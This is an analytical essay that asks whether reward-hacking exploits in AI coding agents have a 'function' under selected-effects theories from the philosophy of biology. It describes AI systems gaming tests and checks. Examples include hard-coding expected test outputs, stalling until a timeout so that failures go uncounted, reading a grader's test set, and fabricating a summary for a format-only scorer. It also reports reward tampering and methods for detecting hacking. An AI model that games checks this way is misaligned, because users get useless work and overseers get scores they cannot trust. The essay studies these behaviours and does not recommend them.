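# Reward exploits first found after training, and why selection history gives them no function

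## The claim, and the terms needed to state it

Reward hacking is the tendency of AI models to score well on a measure of performance without doing the task that the measure stands in for. It bears on an old question in the philosophy of biology, which is why a heart is for pumping blood and not for making a thumping noise, when it does both. One influential answer is that pumping kept earlier hearts in existence, while thumping was only a side effect. Training an AI model looks like a similar history, since it strengthens whatever scores well. An exploit that scored well in training may therefore count as something the model is for. An exploit that the model first finds after training has no such history, so on the same theory it would seem not to be a function of the model.

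### A coding agent before and after release

Suppose a company builds a coding agent from a large language model and an ordinary program. The model is a neural network that takes in text and returns text. The program carries out the commands the model writes and sends back the results. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) calls this program the harness and uses the word "agent" only for the model working inside it.

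The company trains the agent on thousands of small programming tasks. One task is to write a function that computes postage from a parcel's weight and destination. A set of tests runs the function on a handful of parcels and compares the results with the correct prices. An attempt gets a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The agent makes many attempts. In most it tries to compute the postage, and many fail. In a few it writes a function that checks for the test parcels and returns their correct prices, such as 7.40 for two kilograms to zone B, but returns a wrong price for any other parcel. Because these attempts pass the tests and get a reward of 1, the training procedure adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that fix how it responds) to make such code more likely. After enough rounds, the agent hard-codes expected outputs quite regularly on hard tasks when it can see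 the tests.

Then the company freezes the weights and starts selling the agent. A warehouse firm asks it for a program that packs orders into as few boxes as possible. The firm has its own checker, which runs the program on 500 past orders, cuts off any run that takes longer than ten seconds, and prints the percentage of *finished* runs in which the packing was correct. The agent reads the checker's code and writes a program that packs the 320 simple orders correctly and, on the other 180, runs an empty loop until the time limit ends the run. The checker prints 100%. Suppose too that no checker in training had this flaw or a similar one, and that stalling never earned the agent a reward.

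Both halves of the story have real counterparts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in its 2025 system card (the document a developer issues with a model to describe its tests) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that the model sometimes returned expected test values instead of a general solution, typically after several failed attempts at a general one. Anthropic traced this behaviour to reward hacking during training. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview contains a closer match to the warehouse, describing two hacks that no earlier model had shown in the same evaluations. In one task, the model had to speed up the training of a language model. It moved the relevant computation into a function that ran outside the timed call, so the timer measured little more than a lookup. In a forecasting task, it found the grader's test set and trained its forecasting model on that.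 These hacks were new to the evaluations but not necessarily to the model, since something similar may have earned reward in training. That difference matters to the argument below.

### Reward, policy and deployment

A reward is a number that the training procedure assigns to an attempt, nearly always as a proxy for something harder to measure. In the example used here, from *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), passing unit tests is a proxy for working code. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the *observed* reward, which the agent receives, from the *intended* reward, which would have encouraged the task the designers had in mind. For the hard-coded postage function, the observed reward is 1 and the intended reward is 0. Of the two, only the observed reward affects how training adjusts the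 weights. As Gui observes, training therefore reinforces a behaviour that meets the letter of the reward but violates its intent, just as it would reinforce a real solution.

Training changes the policy, which is the trained model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. The policy is often written π(*a* | *s*), the probability of action *a* in situation *s*. When the hard-coded function earns its reward, training raises the probability of hard-coding in similar situations.

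Deployment is any use of the model after its weights are fixed. This includes the warehouse job, and also a developer's own evaluations of a finished model, provided that the results are not used to update the weights. The agent can still respond to what it reads in deployment. Reading the checker's code changes the situation *s*, and therefore which actions the policy makes likely, but the policy π itself stays the same. The policy produces the stalling program, but the program's success does not change any of the policy's probabilities, whereas each success of hard-coding in training made hard-coding more probable.

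An exploit is a behaviour that scores well on a check while failing the task the check was meant to measure. The more common phrase, "reward hacking", is ambiguous. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, note that some writers use it only for exploitation during training, while others use it for any exploitation of an evaluation, during training or after. They study exploitation in deployment. In one of their environments, a model has to summarise a set of articles, one of which is missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the scoring script, found that it checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary.

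But an exploit seen after training may also have been rewarded during training. If the released agent hard-codes outputs for a customer, it is repeating a behaviour that training rewarded thousands of times. So exploits need sorting by type, meaning how they work. A *reinforced exploit* occurred in training, earned reward there, and became more likely as a result. A *novel exploit* belongs to a type that the model was never rewarded for in training. For the coding agent, hard-coding is a reinforced exploit wherever it occurs, and stalling is a novel one.

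### Specification gaming and reward tampering

Hard-coding and stalling have something in common: in neither case does the agent touch the thing that scores it. The postage tests run as written, and so does the warehouse checker. Reaching a high score by an unintended solution, with the scoring mechanism left alone, is specification gaming. Reward tampering is altering the mechanism that computes or records the reward. The agent would have tampered if it had edited the checker to print 100% whatever happened. (Once the weights are fixed no reward reaches the model, and in deployment the word can only mean the score that the checker gives.)

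Everitt and colleagues define reward tampering as inappropriate influence on the reward process and explicitly exclude merely gaming a reward function. They distinguish changing the program that computes the reward from corrupting the information that the program receives. Rewriting the warehouse checker would be the first kind of tampering, and swapping the 500 stored orders for 500 easy ones would be the second.

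Engineers often group gaming and tampering together. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, lists both overfitting to visible tests and modifying the tests or the verifier as shortcuts to an undeserved reward. In its review of agent behaviour, overfitting to visible tests was about eight times as common as tampering with the tests. Some cases are borderline. Claude 3.7 Sonnet occasionally edited a troublesome test to match its own code's output, which was tampering only if that test was among those that set the score.

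Specification gaming and reward tampering still need separate evidence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats them as related but distinct phenomena. It reviews a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues in which models trained on a series of increasingly gameable tasks later rewrote their own reward functions in fewer than one in a hundred held-out trials, without being trained to do so. That result cannot show how often models game specifications, nor would a high rate of gaming show that they tamper with reward. The distinction also bears on the thesis that trained models do not pursue reward, because an agent that overwrites its score does more than find a loophole. It matters less for the argument about function, which depends on whether training previously rewarded that type of behaviour, since both tampering and gaming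 can be either reinforced or novel.

### Why function matters here

A function sets a standard that a thing can meet or miss. A heart that cannot pump is defective because pumping is its function, but nobody calls a heart defective for thumping quietly. On the selected-effects theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* calls the etiological theory, the standard comes from past selection. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) apply this idea to AI in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. They describe training as a form of artificial selection and hold that a configuration of weights gets its function from its part in reducing the training error. For the coding agent, this has the awkward result that hard-coding looks like one of its functions, since training retained hard-coding because it brought reward, much as natural selection retained pumping because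 it kept animals alive. An agent that hard-codes a customer's tests then seems to be working properly, and any fault lies with the company's tests.

One could object that rewarded exploits are not functions because the company meant the agent to do something else. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) starts from the idea that a thing's function is what it is designed to do, and the company designed the agent to write working code. But the paper also allows that things designed or selected for one purpose can come to have another, and training rewarded the agent for test results, whatever its designers had in mind. If rewarded exploits do become functions in this way, the next question is whether this is true of every exploit a trained model will ever produce, or only of those that training rewarded.

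### The argument

The claim is that it stops at the exploits training paid for. As an argument it runs:

(1) A thing has a function only if earlier things of its type were retained because of that effect.

(2) No earlier instance of a novel exploit was retained in training because it brought reward.

(3) So the novel exploit is not a function of the model.

"A function of the model" is shorthand for a function that the agent's disposition to stall would have, and the relevant effect is the high score that stalling brings. Premise (2) is safe but not very informative, because it is true by definition: a novel exploit is one whose type training never rewarded. It remains open whether stalling, or any exploit by a real model, counts as novel. That depends on how broadly one defines the types and on training records that outsiders seldom see.

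The premises also differ in scope. Premise (1) covers retention of any kind, but premise (2) covers only retention in training, so the conclusion follows only if no other process retained earlier instances of the exploit for their effect.

Training clearly helped cause the stalling, since an untrained network could not have read the checker's code, let alone seen how to use it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and in every pair the later model exploited its specifications more often. This is consistent with (3), because training can help cause a behavior without giving it a function, just as hearts cause thumping without thumping being their function.

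The claim also doesn't imply that exploits are rare or harmless. The warehouse firm's packing program is useless whether or not the claim is true. The security company Gray Swan measured how often current models cheat for a higher score. *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* (Fakti.bg, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rates like these combine reinforced and novel exploits.

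The claim also does not imply that the stalling is a malfunction. A thing malfunctions when it fails to do what it has the function of doing. Stalling is not one of the agent's functions, but the agent may or may not have failed to perform one of its functions by stalling.

### Where the argument can be attacked

Premise (1) excludes rival theories of function. On the systemic theory, for example, a part's function is its contribution to what the whole system does, regardless of past selection. Even those who favor selection-based theories may find the premise too strict. In *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, Roloff responds to the complaint that the philosopher Ruth Millikan's selection-based theory cannot give functions to traits that first appear within one organism's lifetime. Roloff argues that the complaint misreads Millikan, and that her theory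 allows new items to get functions from the older mechanisms that produce them.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) accepts that language models go through something like learning but calls it "less clear" that they go through the relevant kind of selection. If training does not involve that kind of selection, the selected-effects theory gives hard-coding no function either, and so no longer distinguishes between the coding agent's two exploits.

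The most serious objection concerns how broadly to define "type". Stalling has no precedent in the agent's training if it is described as looping until a time limit, but it has thousands if it is described as getting a high score from a flawed check, since every hard-coded function is then a precedent. The behavior of recent models gives the broader description some support. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* contrasts older systems, which found exploits through random exploration, with newer ones, which often reason about how someone will evaluate them and act on their conclusions. If training selected a general disposition to do this, stalling may inherit that disposition's function.

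Finally, selection may continue after training. Customers keep some models and drop others, and developers choose which version to build on, so an exploit that first appeared in one warehouse could eventually acquire the selection history that premise (1) requires.

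## How selection gives a thing a function, and whether training counts

Under premise (1), a thing's function depends on why earlier things of its type lasted. Philosophers of biology developed this idea by revising a short definition of function that Larry Wright proposed in 1973. Critics found absurd cases that satisfied his definition, so later writers added conditions to exclude them. Training an AI model meets some of these conditions more clearly than others.

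### Why pumping and not thumping

Effects come after their causes, so it is odd to explain a thing by what it does. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, illustrate the difficulty with photosynthesis. A plant needs chlorophyll before it can make energy from light, so it seems that the energy can't explain the chlorophyll. Selected-effects theorists answer that a leaf contains chlorophyll because of the energy made by earlier plants, not the energy it makes itself. That earlier energy kept those plants alive long enough to leave offspring, which inherited the chlorophyll.

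Wright's definition has two clauses, which Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, quotes from Wright's 1976 book. Slightly reworded, the function of X is Z when

(a) X is there because it does Z, and

(b) Z results from X's being there.

Pumping satisfies both clauses. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more descendants, so hearts are there because they pump, and the pumping results from the hearts being there. Thumping satisfies only (b), because there would be just as many hearts if they pumped silently. Doctors can use the sound to find a faulty valve, but that benefit does not explain why people have hearts. Godfrey-Smith credits Wright with constant attention to this difference between a function and a lucky benefit. Reliable inheritance does not by itself give a trait a function either. Heart muscle is red in every generation, as García-Valdecasas and Deacon point out, but selection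 never favoured a heart for its colour.

Because a thing's function depends on its history under this theory, a thing can have a function it cannot perform. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) gives the example of a defective can opener that cannot open cans. Opening cans is still its function, and pumping is still the function of a diseased heart.

### The leaking hose, and Millikan's repair

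Wright's definition is too broad. Christopher Boorse published a set of counterexamples in 1976, and Butlin (2022) retells one of them in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*. A gas hose springs a leak, and the escaping gas poisons anyone who tries to mend it, so the leak persists. The leak is still there because it lets out gas, and the gas escapes because the leak is there. Both clauses of the definition hold, so the leak should have the function of letting out gas, but nobody believes that it does. Godfrey-Smith adapts another of Boorse's cases, in which a small rock in a fast stream holds up a larger one. The small rock would wash away without the larger rock on top of it, so on Wright's definition its function is to hold up the larger rock.

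Ruth Millikan fixes this problem by requiring ancestry. On her theory, as Roloff sets it out, an item has a direct proper function only if it belongs to a family of items linked by reproduction and selection favoured its ancestors in that family for producing the effect in question. A heart qualifies because it descends from hearts that pumped. The leak does not qualify because it is not a copy of an earlier leak, and the small rock does not because it has no ancestors.

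Millikan's requirement excludes the leak, but Godfrey-Smith points out that it also seems to exclude a good deal of learning, at least where direct functions are concerned. The philosopher Fred Dretske had used something like Wright's definition to explain what animals learn. Butlin introduces Dretske's theory with the example of a bird that learns to eat red pellets. When a red pellet is in view, the bird's visual system enters a certain state. Eating the pellets turns out well for the bird, and the visual state comes to trigger pecking. It does so *because* it indicates red pellets, so on Wright's definition indicating red pellets is its function. But this connection formed once, in one bird, and Godfrey-Smith finds it very hard to see such a connection as the latest member of a line of copies.

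### Retention without copying

Justin Garson's generalized selected-effects theory, set out in a 2019 book and in a paper with David Papineau, drops the requirement of copying. It is enough that some items in a population lasted longer than others because of what they did. His standard example is the growing brain, which makes far more connections between neurons than it will keep. According to García-Valdecasas and Deacon, the connections that tend to fire together survive and the rest disappear. A surviving synapse is not a copy, but it outlasted others because it had effects they lacked. Garson also applies the theory to behaviour that an animal repeats because it brought a reward.

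According to Roloff, the main argument for the generalized theory is that the reasons for accepting Millikan's theory apply just as well where nothing reproduces. If so, requiring reproduction is arbitrary. But that requirement did exclude the leaking hose, so Garson needs another way to exclude it. He does this by requiring a population, since a single leak in a single hose persists without outlasting rival leaks.

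That works for Boorse's case as he told it. But a critic could imagine a cellar full of leaking hoses, in which repairers mend the harmless leaks while the poisonous ones last longer because of their gas. Garson would then have to accept that the poisonous leaks have a function, or say more about what makes a collection a population. The same question arises for neural networks, where it is not obvious what the members of the population would be.

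### The first of its kind

On Millikan's theory and on Garson's, a function depends on what happened to earlier items, so the first item of a new kind has no function. Roloff states this rule in a footnote and applies it to both theories. The theories differ only in that Millikan requires reproduction before a function can arise, while Garson also accepts retention. The one exception to the rule is that a new item can have a function if it was produced by a mechanism that selection has already shaped, as when a chameleon's skin turns a shade that no chameleon has turned before. The most serious objection to the argument depends on this exception. Roloff adds as a corollary that a device that is itself the first of its kind has no function to pass on to whatever it produces.

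Feathers show how the rule works for something that already has a function. According to García-Valdecasas and Deacon, fossils suggest that feathers first evolved in dinosaurs as insulation and only much later helped animals to fly. The first feathers that slowed an animal's fall from a branch would still have been for keeping it warm. Slowing the fall would have been a useful accident, because no earlier feathers had persisted by doing so. After many generations in which gliders survived better than their neighbours, feathers were also for flight.

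The same is true in training. When the coding agent first hard-coded the postage prices, that program had no function either, because training had not yet retained hard-coding for its effect. Later hard-coded programs existed partly because earlier ones had been rewarded. Garson holds that nothing in biology acquires a function until it has gone through "a few rounds of selection", which in training would mean a few rounds of reward and adjustment.

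The word "first" can mislead, because later occurrences of an exploit can lack a function too. Suppose the company sells the agent to ten thousand warehouses with the same faulty checker, and the agent stalls in every one. Even the last stall has no function, because none of the earlier ones changed the weights. On these theories, repeating a behaviour doesn't give it a function unless something keeps the behaviour going because of what it achieved.

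### Swampman

Millikan asks her readers to imagine that scattered molecules converge by accident and form an exact double of the reader in the next chair. Philosophers usually call such a replica Swampman, after a version in which it emerges from a swamp. Under the rule, circulating blood is not the function of the organ that pumps blood in the double's chest, because the organ is not a copy of earlier hearts and no selected mechanism produced it. When the double scratches an itch, the scratching has no function either. Many people find this consequence of the rule hard to believe.

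Millikan accepted this consequence. She wants to say what functions are, as a chemist says what gold is, rather than describe how people use the word "function". A competent speaker of English may mistake fool's gold for gold. In her view, someone who credits the double's "heart" with a function makes the same kind of mistake, because the "heart" has the outward marks of purpose without the history behind them. Butlin similarly holds that Swampman would not immediately be an agent.

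Critics reply that the double's heart does everything a heart does. Millikan admits that many people find it obvious that an exact double of a thing with a function has the same function, and that the rival definitions she discusses all agree. García-Valdecasas and Deacon offer a more realistic case, in which a mutation gives an animal a new organ that helps it survive. They ask whether the organ becomes functional only in the next generation. They also note that William Harvey discovered what the heart does two centuries before Darwin. If functions come from natural selection, Harvey seems to have been right about the heart's function only by luck.

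Millikan's comparison with chemistry handles the Harvey case well, since people could recognise water long before anyone knew its composition. The mutant organ is harder because such a case could really occur. A defender can agree that the organ benefits the animal and deny only that the benefit explains why the organ is there. Whether that is enough depends on what one wants to use the word "function" for. Godfrey-Smith recommends keeping two senses strictly apart, one for effects that explain why a thing exists and another for effects that explain how a larger system works. The mutant organ then has a function in the second sense from the start.

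Millikan also replies that in the real world, complicated and goal-directed things always have the right history, so present appearances are an "infallible index" of function. Swampman does not threaten this claim, because Swampmen do not occur. Stalling is a harder case because it is real, complicated and looks goal-directed, since the agent fits its program to a gap in the checker. If stalling has no function, it has the marks of purpose without the history, and it is not a cosmic accident. Millikan would have to give up the index or use the exception for selected mechanisms to find a function for stalling.

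Swampman also implies that anyone studying a neural network needs to know how its weights came about to establish a function, because inspecting the weights or watching behaviour is not enough. Suppose a computer filled a blank network with random weights that happened to match the released coding agent's exactly. This network would hard-code expected outputs as readily as the trained one, but its hard-coding would have no function. Butlin discusses a less fanciful pair, in which one system is trained by reward and a second is trained to imitate the first one's choices. The two can behave identically, yet Butlin counts only the first as an agent, because only its training was sensitive to the results of its actions.

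### A filter that does no work

García-Valdecasas and Deacon think these puzzles point to a deeper fault in the theory. They describe natural selection as a passive filter on traits, which does none of the physical work by which an organism keeps itself alive and reproduces. A heart had to move blood usefully before selection could favour it, so in their view the benefit comes first and selection at most confirms it. They conclude that defining functions by selection leads to a regress. Today's hearts get their function from what earlier hearts did, those hearts got theirs from still earlier ones, and the theory never reaches the point where functional work begins.

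The regress looks less vicious than they suggest, because the theory requires only that an earlier effect helped to keep the trait in existence, not that it was already a function. Some early vessel could have moved fluid around a body without having the function of doing so, and functions could begin with its descendants. This reply amounts to the rule that the first of a kind has no function, so it will not reassure people who find that rule intolerable.

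García-Valdecasas and Deacon also criticize what they call "bare" versions of the theory, which require only that a trait belong to a line of copies that had the same effects. They object that these versions do not distinguish proper functions from incidental ones, or working traits from neutral or defective ones. An impacted wisdom tooth, they observe, is inherited too and would have to count as functional. Premise (1) also requires that earlier items lasted *because of* the effect.

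They propose that a function is work an organism does, moment by moment, against its tendency to decay. On this view the mutant organ would have a function at once, and presumably so would Swampman's heart. The coding agent does no work to keep itself in existence, so stalling would still have no function, though no longer because it is new, and hard-coding would have none either.

### The case that training counts

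Butlin gives a general five-element recipe for processes that create norms, meaning non-arbitrary standards by which an activity can go well or badly. Evolution and learning both have all five elements. The right-hand column below applies the recipe to the coding agent.

| Element | Natural selection | Training the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| An entity with features that the process preserves or modifies | A population and its traits | The network and its weights |
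| An environment | The habitat | The programming tasks and their tests |
| Inputs from the environment | The conditions facing each generation | The task descriptions and the results of commands |
| Outputs that affect the environment | What the organisms do | The code and commands |
| Feedback that determines which features last | Numbers of offspring | The reward |

Butlin says that when feedback stabilises a feature, the feature's function is to produce the effect that led feedback to stabilise it. On this account, the agent's disposition to hard-code has the function of making tests pass.

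A leak in a hose may seem to be stabilised by its effects too, so Butlin needs a reason to include learning and exclude the leak. He draws it from Nicholas Shea's 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science*. Shea lists the kinds of process that can create a function, rather than looking for a single definition, and his list includes both natural selection and learning from feedback. Learning qualifies because it builds complex systems that can reliably bring about an outcome in varying circumstances. Butlin adds that learning accumulates improvements, as evolution does, and that every real form of learning is itself a product of natural selection or design. The process by which a leak persists has none of these features.

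Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, uses Shea's account to work out a language model's task by asking which property of an output caused training to stabilise the disposition to produce it. A frog, for example, snaps at small black flying things, but the habit lasted because those things were usually flies, which are food. The frog's task is therefore to catch food, and it fails when it catches a black speck that isn't food.

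Language models first learn to predict the next word of existing texts, and many are then trained further on human ratings of their answers. Williams argues that these two stages set different tasks. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. A model trained only on prediction would still succeed by answering "Warsaw", because that is what people would write. The same answer would be a failure for a model trained on ratings for truthful answers, because its training favoured truth, among other things.

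Under this method, the coding agent's task is to pass tests, because only the observed reward affected the weights. A hard-coded program therefore succeeds at the task. To select for correct code, an engineer would need feedback that depends on whether the code is correct.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein treat training as artificial selection. The one crucial difference they see from evolution is that mutations are random, while training pushes the weights towards lower error. They judge that this does not matter here, because both processes give a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. They seem to be right, at least about randomness, since neither Millikan nor Garson requires variation to be random, and a dog breeder who could order a mutation on purpose would still be selecting.

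### What freezing does

If training does create functions, does a model keep them once training stops? Butlin considers a closely related question, whether a system is still an agent after engineers have frozen it. It isn't if agents are things that can learn, but it is if agents are things that act as they do because of what they learned. Butlin prefers the second view, partly because it allows the standards that apply to a system to depend on its history. By the same reasoning, hard-coding keeps its function when the agent is deployed in the warehouse.

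If an agent's weights are frozen, the functions its traits gained in training remain after release, at least on a test by Paul Griffiths that García-Valdecasas and Deacon describe. One could object that Godfrey-Smith ties a trait's function to whatever has maintained it *recently*, which lets a biologist say that an ostrich's wings are no longer for flying. No reward has maintained hard-coding since the agent's release, so its function may be lapsing too. But Griffiths counts a contribution as recent if it falls within the last period long enough for the trait to have begun to degenerate had it been useless. Ostrich wings degenerate when flight is no longer useful, whereas frozen weights do not degenerate, so what happened in training still counts as recent.

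The test could matter more within training. A company might reward hard-coding by mistake for a month, fix the coding tests, and train for another six months. If hard-coding then survives as a weak habit that is no longer rewarded, it looks like a vestige, and on Godfrey-Smith's view it has probably lost its function.

### One network, and no rivals

Evolution works on many organisms, most of which leave fewer descendants than the best, whereas gradient descent, the usual method of training, works on a single network, which has no competitors. At each step, it calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have improved the result, and moves the weight a little in that direction. It is not clear that training *retains* arrangements of weights, as Goldstein and Levinstein put it, since each step overwrites the previous arrangement.

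This would be a serious difference if selection requires alternatives. García-Valdecasas and Deacon insist that without a surplus of offspring, antibodies or synapses, most of them expendable, "there can be no selection".

Reinforcement learning, the kind of training that uses rewards, does supply a surplus, but it is a surplus of attempts at the postage task rather than of networks. When reward makes some ways of tackling the task more probable, the others become less probable, because the probabilities in π(*a* | *s*) must add up to 1. If hard-coding rises from 2% of attempts to 40%, the rest fall from 98% to 60%. The different ways of tackling the task therefore compete for a limited share of attempts, much as gene variants compete for places in a population.

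The case is weaker for learning to predict text. As Butlin explains, the feedback specifies the correct output, so the network is corrected towards an answer it may never have produced, rather than trying several answers and keeping the best. Butlin thinks that learning from rewards and learning to predict text both create functions. On Shea's account they do, since Shea requires only stabilisation by feedback, not competition between alternatives. Garson's theory fits rewarded behaviour fairly well if alternative ways of acting can form a population, and his own inclusion of reward learning in animals suggests that they can. It fits correction towards a given answer badly. Exploits like hard-coding come from training on rewards, so the argument does not depend on whether learning to predict text creates functions.

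### Nothing plainly reproduces

A second obstacle to applying Millikan's direct proper functions is that an adjusted network is the same network with different weights, not the offspring of the old one. The agent's tenth hard-coded program also isn't a copy of its ninth in any ordinary sense, since the agent writes it afresh for a different task with different prices. The two are connected because the ninth program's success altered the weights that produced the tenth.

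It is unclear whether that connection amounts to reproduction. Millikan says that "reproduction" needs a careful definition, and that her theory as a whole covers learned behaviours. Godfrey-Smith doubts that what an individual learns belongs to a line of copies. Both could be right, because on Millikan's theory an item without a direct function can still get a function from the mechanism that produced it. Companies copy finished weights from one machine to another, which is as clear a case of reproduction as any. But this copies every disposition alike, whatever it achieved, so copying does not by itself select among dispositions.

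This obstacle doesn't affect Wright's definition, Garson's theory or Shea's account, since none of them requires copies. Of the three, Wright's supports the argument least. A stalling program is arguably there because it gets a high score, since the agent read the checker and wrote the program to suit it. A definition loose enough to give the leak a function may well give stalling one too.

Millikan's theory creates a different difficulty. If hard-coding cannot have a direct proper function, it can have only one derived from the process that taught the agent to hard-code. Stalling could then arguably have a derived function too, since it also came from a network that training shaped. The contrast between the two exploits is sharpest on Garson's and Shea's accounts, where hard-coding gets its function from its own record of success, which stalling lacks.

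## What reinforcement learning strengthens, and exploits it did strengthen

On Garson's and Shea's accounts, hard-coding has a function because reward made it more likely. But a single reward changes the probability of every action available to the model, including actions it has never tried. Stalling could therefore have become more likely during training without ever occurring. Whether that would count as a selection history depends on how a reward changes a network.

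### One reward, three probabilities

Suppose that the coding agent can tackle the postage task in three ways. It writes an honest solution with probability 0.70, hard-codes the test prices with probability 0.299, and uses some new exploit with probability 0.001. Behind each probability is a score called a logit, *z*. A formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

π(*b*) = exp(*z*(*b*)) / Σ exp(*z*(*c*)), where the sum runs over all the actions *c*.

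Raising one logit makes that action more likely and takes probability from the others.

After each attempt, the training procedure works out an *advantage*, *A*, by comparing the attempt's reward with the average for attempts at the same task. If three attempts in ten pass, a pass has an advantage of 0.7 and a failure has one of −0.3. The procedure then changes the logit of every action *b*, including those the agent did not take, by

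Δ*z*(*b*) = η*A*(1[*a* = *b*] − π(*b*)).

Here *a* is the action the agent took, and η is a small number that sets the step size. The term 1[*a* = *b*] equals 1 when *b* is the action taken and 0 otherwise. The whole bracket is the rate at which log π(*a*) changes as *z*(*b*) increases. So a positive advantage moves the logits in the direction that most quickly makes the agent's action more likely, and a negative advantage moves them the opposite way. This is the simplest policy-gradient update, and companies use refinements of it.

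With η = 0.1 and an advantage of +1 for a reward or −1 for a punishment, a single attempt has these effects:

| What happened | Honest logit | Hard-coding logit | New exploit's logit | New exploit's probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent hard-coded and got a reward | −0.0700 | +0.0701 | −0.0001 | 0.00103 |
| The agent hard-coded and got a punishment | +0.0700 | −0.0701 | +0.0001 | 0.00097 |
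| The agent used the new exploit and got a reward | −0.0700 | −0.0299 | +0.0999 | 0.00117 |

The new exploit's logit hardly changes unless the agent uses the exploit. One reward for using it raises the logit by about 0.1, roughly a thousand times as much as one punishment for hard-coding does.

Rewarding hard-coding lowers the new exploit's logit very slightly, yet the new exploit becomes nearly 3% more likely. This happens because the honest solution's logit falls much further, and the other two actions share the probability it loses. An exploit can therefore become more likely in training just because another action became less likely. The new exploit gains probability only while hard-coding makes up less than about half of the attempts. After that, each further reward for hard-coding lowers the new exploit's probability too.

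The update also cannot strengthen an exploit that never occurs. If the agent has a 0.001 probability of trying a new exploit on each attempt, there is a 37% chance that the exploit will not occur in a thousand attempts. If the probability is one in a million, the exploit will almost certainly not occur in that many attempts, however large its reward.

### What shared weights add

In this example each action had its own logit, so what the agent learned about postage could not affect how it packed boxes. In a neural network, the same weights produce the logits for every action in every situation, so an update that makes one action more likely also changes the logits of other actions.

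Let *g*(*a*) be the gradient of log π(*a* | *s*), meaning the direction in which to move the weights to make action *a* more likely as quickly as possible. Rewarding *a* moves the weights by η*A* times *g*(*a*). To a first approximation, the log-probability of another action *b* then changes by

η*A*(*g*(*a*) · *g*(*b*)),

even if *b* belongs to a different situation. The dot product measures how far the two gradients overlap. It is positive if they point in similar directions, zero if they are at right angles, and negative if they conflict.

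Suppose hard-coding in the postage task and stalling in the packing task overlap by 0.2. With η = 0.1, each reward for hard-coding raises the log-probability of stalling by 0.02. If the overlap stayed the same, a hundred such rewards would raise the log-probability by 2, which multiplies the probability by about 7.4. An agent that would have stalled in one of every thousand packing jobs would then stall in about seven, even though it had never stalled in training.

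Exploits seem to produce similar gradients. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) computed a compressed gradient for each of a model's responses and used a standard algorithm to sort the results into two clusters. They labelled each cluster as hacking or not by inspecting sixteen examples from it. This method detected hacking on logic puzzles and on code with an F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, of about 80%. A rival method, in which a second language model read the written reasoning, scored about 40% on the puzzles and 10% on the code.

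So rewarding one such response probably pushes the network towards others like it. But each of these experiments used a single kind of loophole. In the coding tasks, for example, the prompt contained a leaked hint. The clusters therefore show that instances of the same exploit overlap, but not that different exploits, such as hard-coding and stalling, overlap with each other.

In one released product, a reward applied in one situation also changed the model's behaviour in others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how its models came to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had trained the model with a reward meant to encourage the style of "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could select, and the reward turned out to favour mentions of these creatures. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as mentions rose under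 those instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion without them.

Shared weights may not fully explain the habit's spread in later models, because models also learn it directly from training examples that contain it. OpenAI reused some model outputs as examples for further training, and it found many mentions of goblins in the examples for GPT-5.5.

### Influence without selection

If rewards for hard-coding made stalling more likely, training is part of why the agent stalls, but it does not follow that training selected stalling. Premise (1) requires that earlier items lasted because of their effect, and stalling's effect is the high score it gets from the warehouse checker.

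One way to test this is to imagine that a behavior had a different effect and ask whether training would have gone differently. Suppose every checker in training had counted an unfinished run as wrong, so that stalling would have failed. If the agent never stalled in training, it would still have received the same rewards and updates, and would have been just as likely to stall afterward. Whether stalling worked therefore had no effect on how likely the agent became to stall. But if hard-coded programs had failed their tests, training would have made hard-coding rarer.

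The overlap between the two gradients doesn't change this, because it depends on how the network computes its actions and would be the same whether stalling earned 100% or nothing. The overlap might exist because both exploits use a common skill, such as reading a checker to find what it misses, and training may well have selected that skill. Whether stalling could inherit a function from the skill is a separate question.

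The same test applies to things the agent did do in training. A language model writes an attempt as a long series of tokens (words or parts of words), each with its own softmax, and the log-probability of the attempt is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. A reward for the attempt therefore strengthens all of it, including parts that had nothing to do with the result. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained the open model GPT-OSS 120b, which usually wrote something like "let's cheat" before it cheated. If those words help the model plan the exploit, reward may have selected them for that. If they only accompany the exploit, they became common because they were part of an attempt that worked, just as the red color of heart muscle became common because it was part of a working heart.

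OpenAI's investigation of the goblins suggests how to tell the two apart. Its engineers compared the rewards for outputs with and without the creature words on the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward scored the outputs with the words higher. The words probably did not just happen to appear in good answers, because the comparison held the task fixed. But the answers could still differ in other ways, so a playful tone that often accompanies the words could account for some of the difference.

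### A grader that missed edited tests

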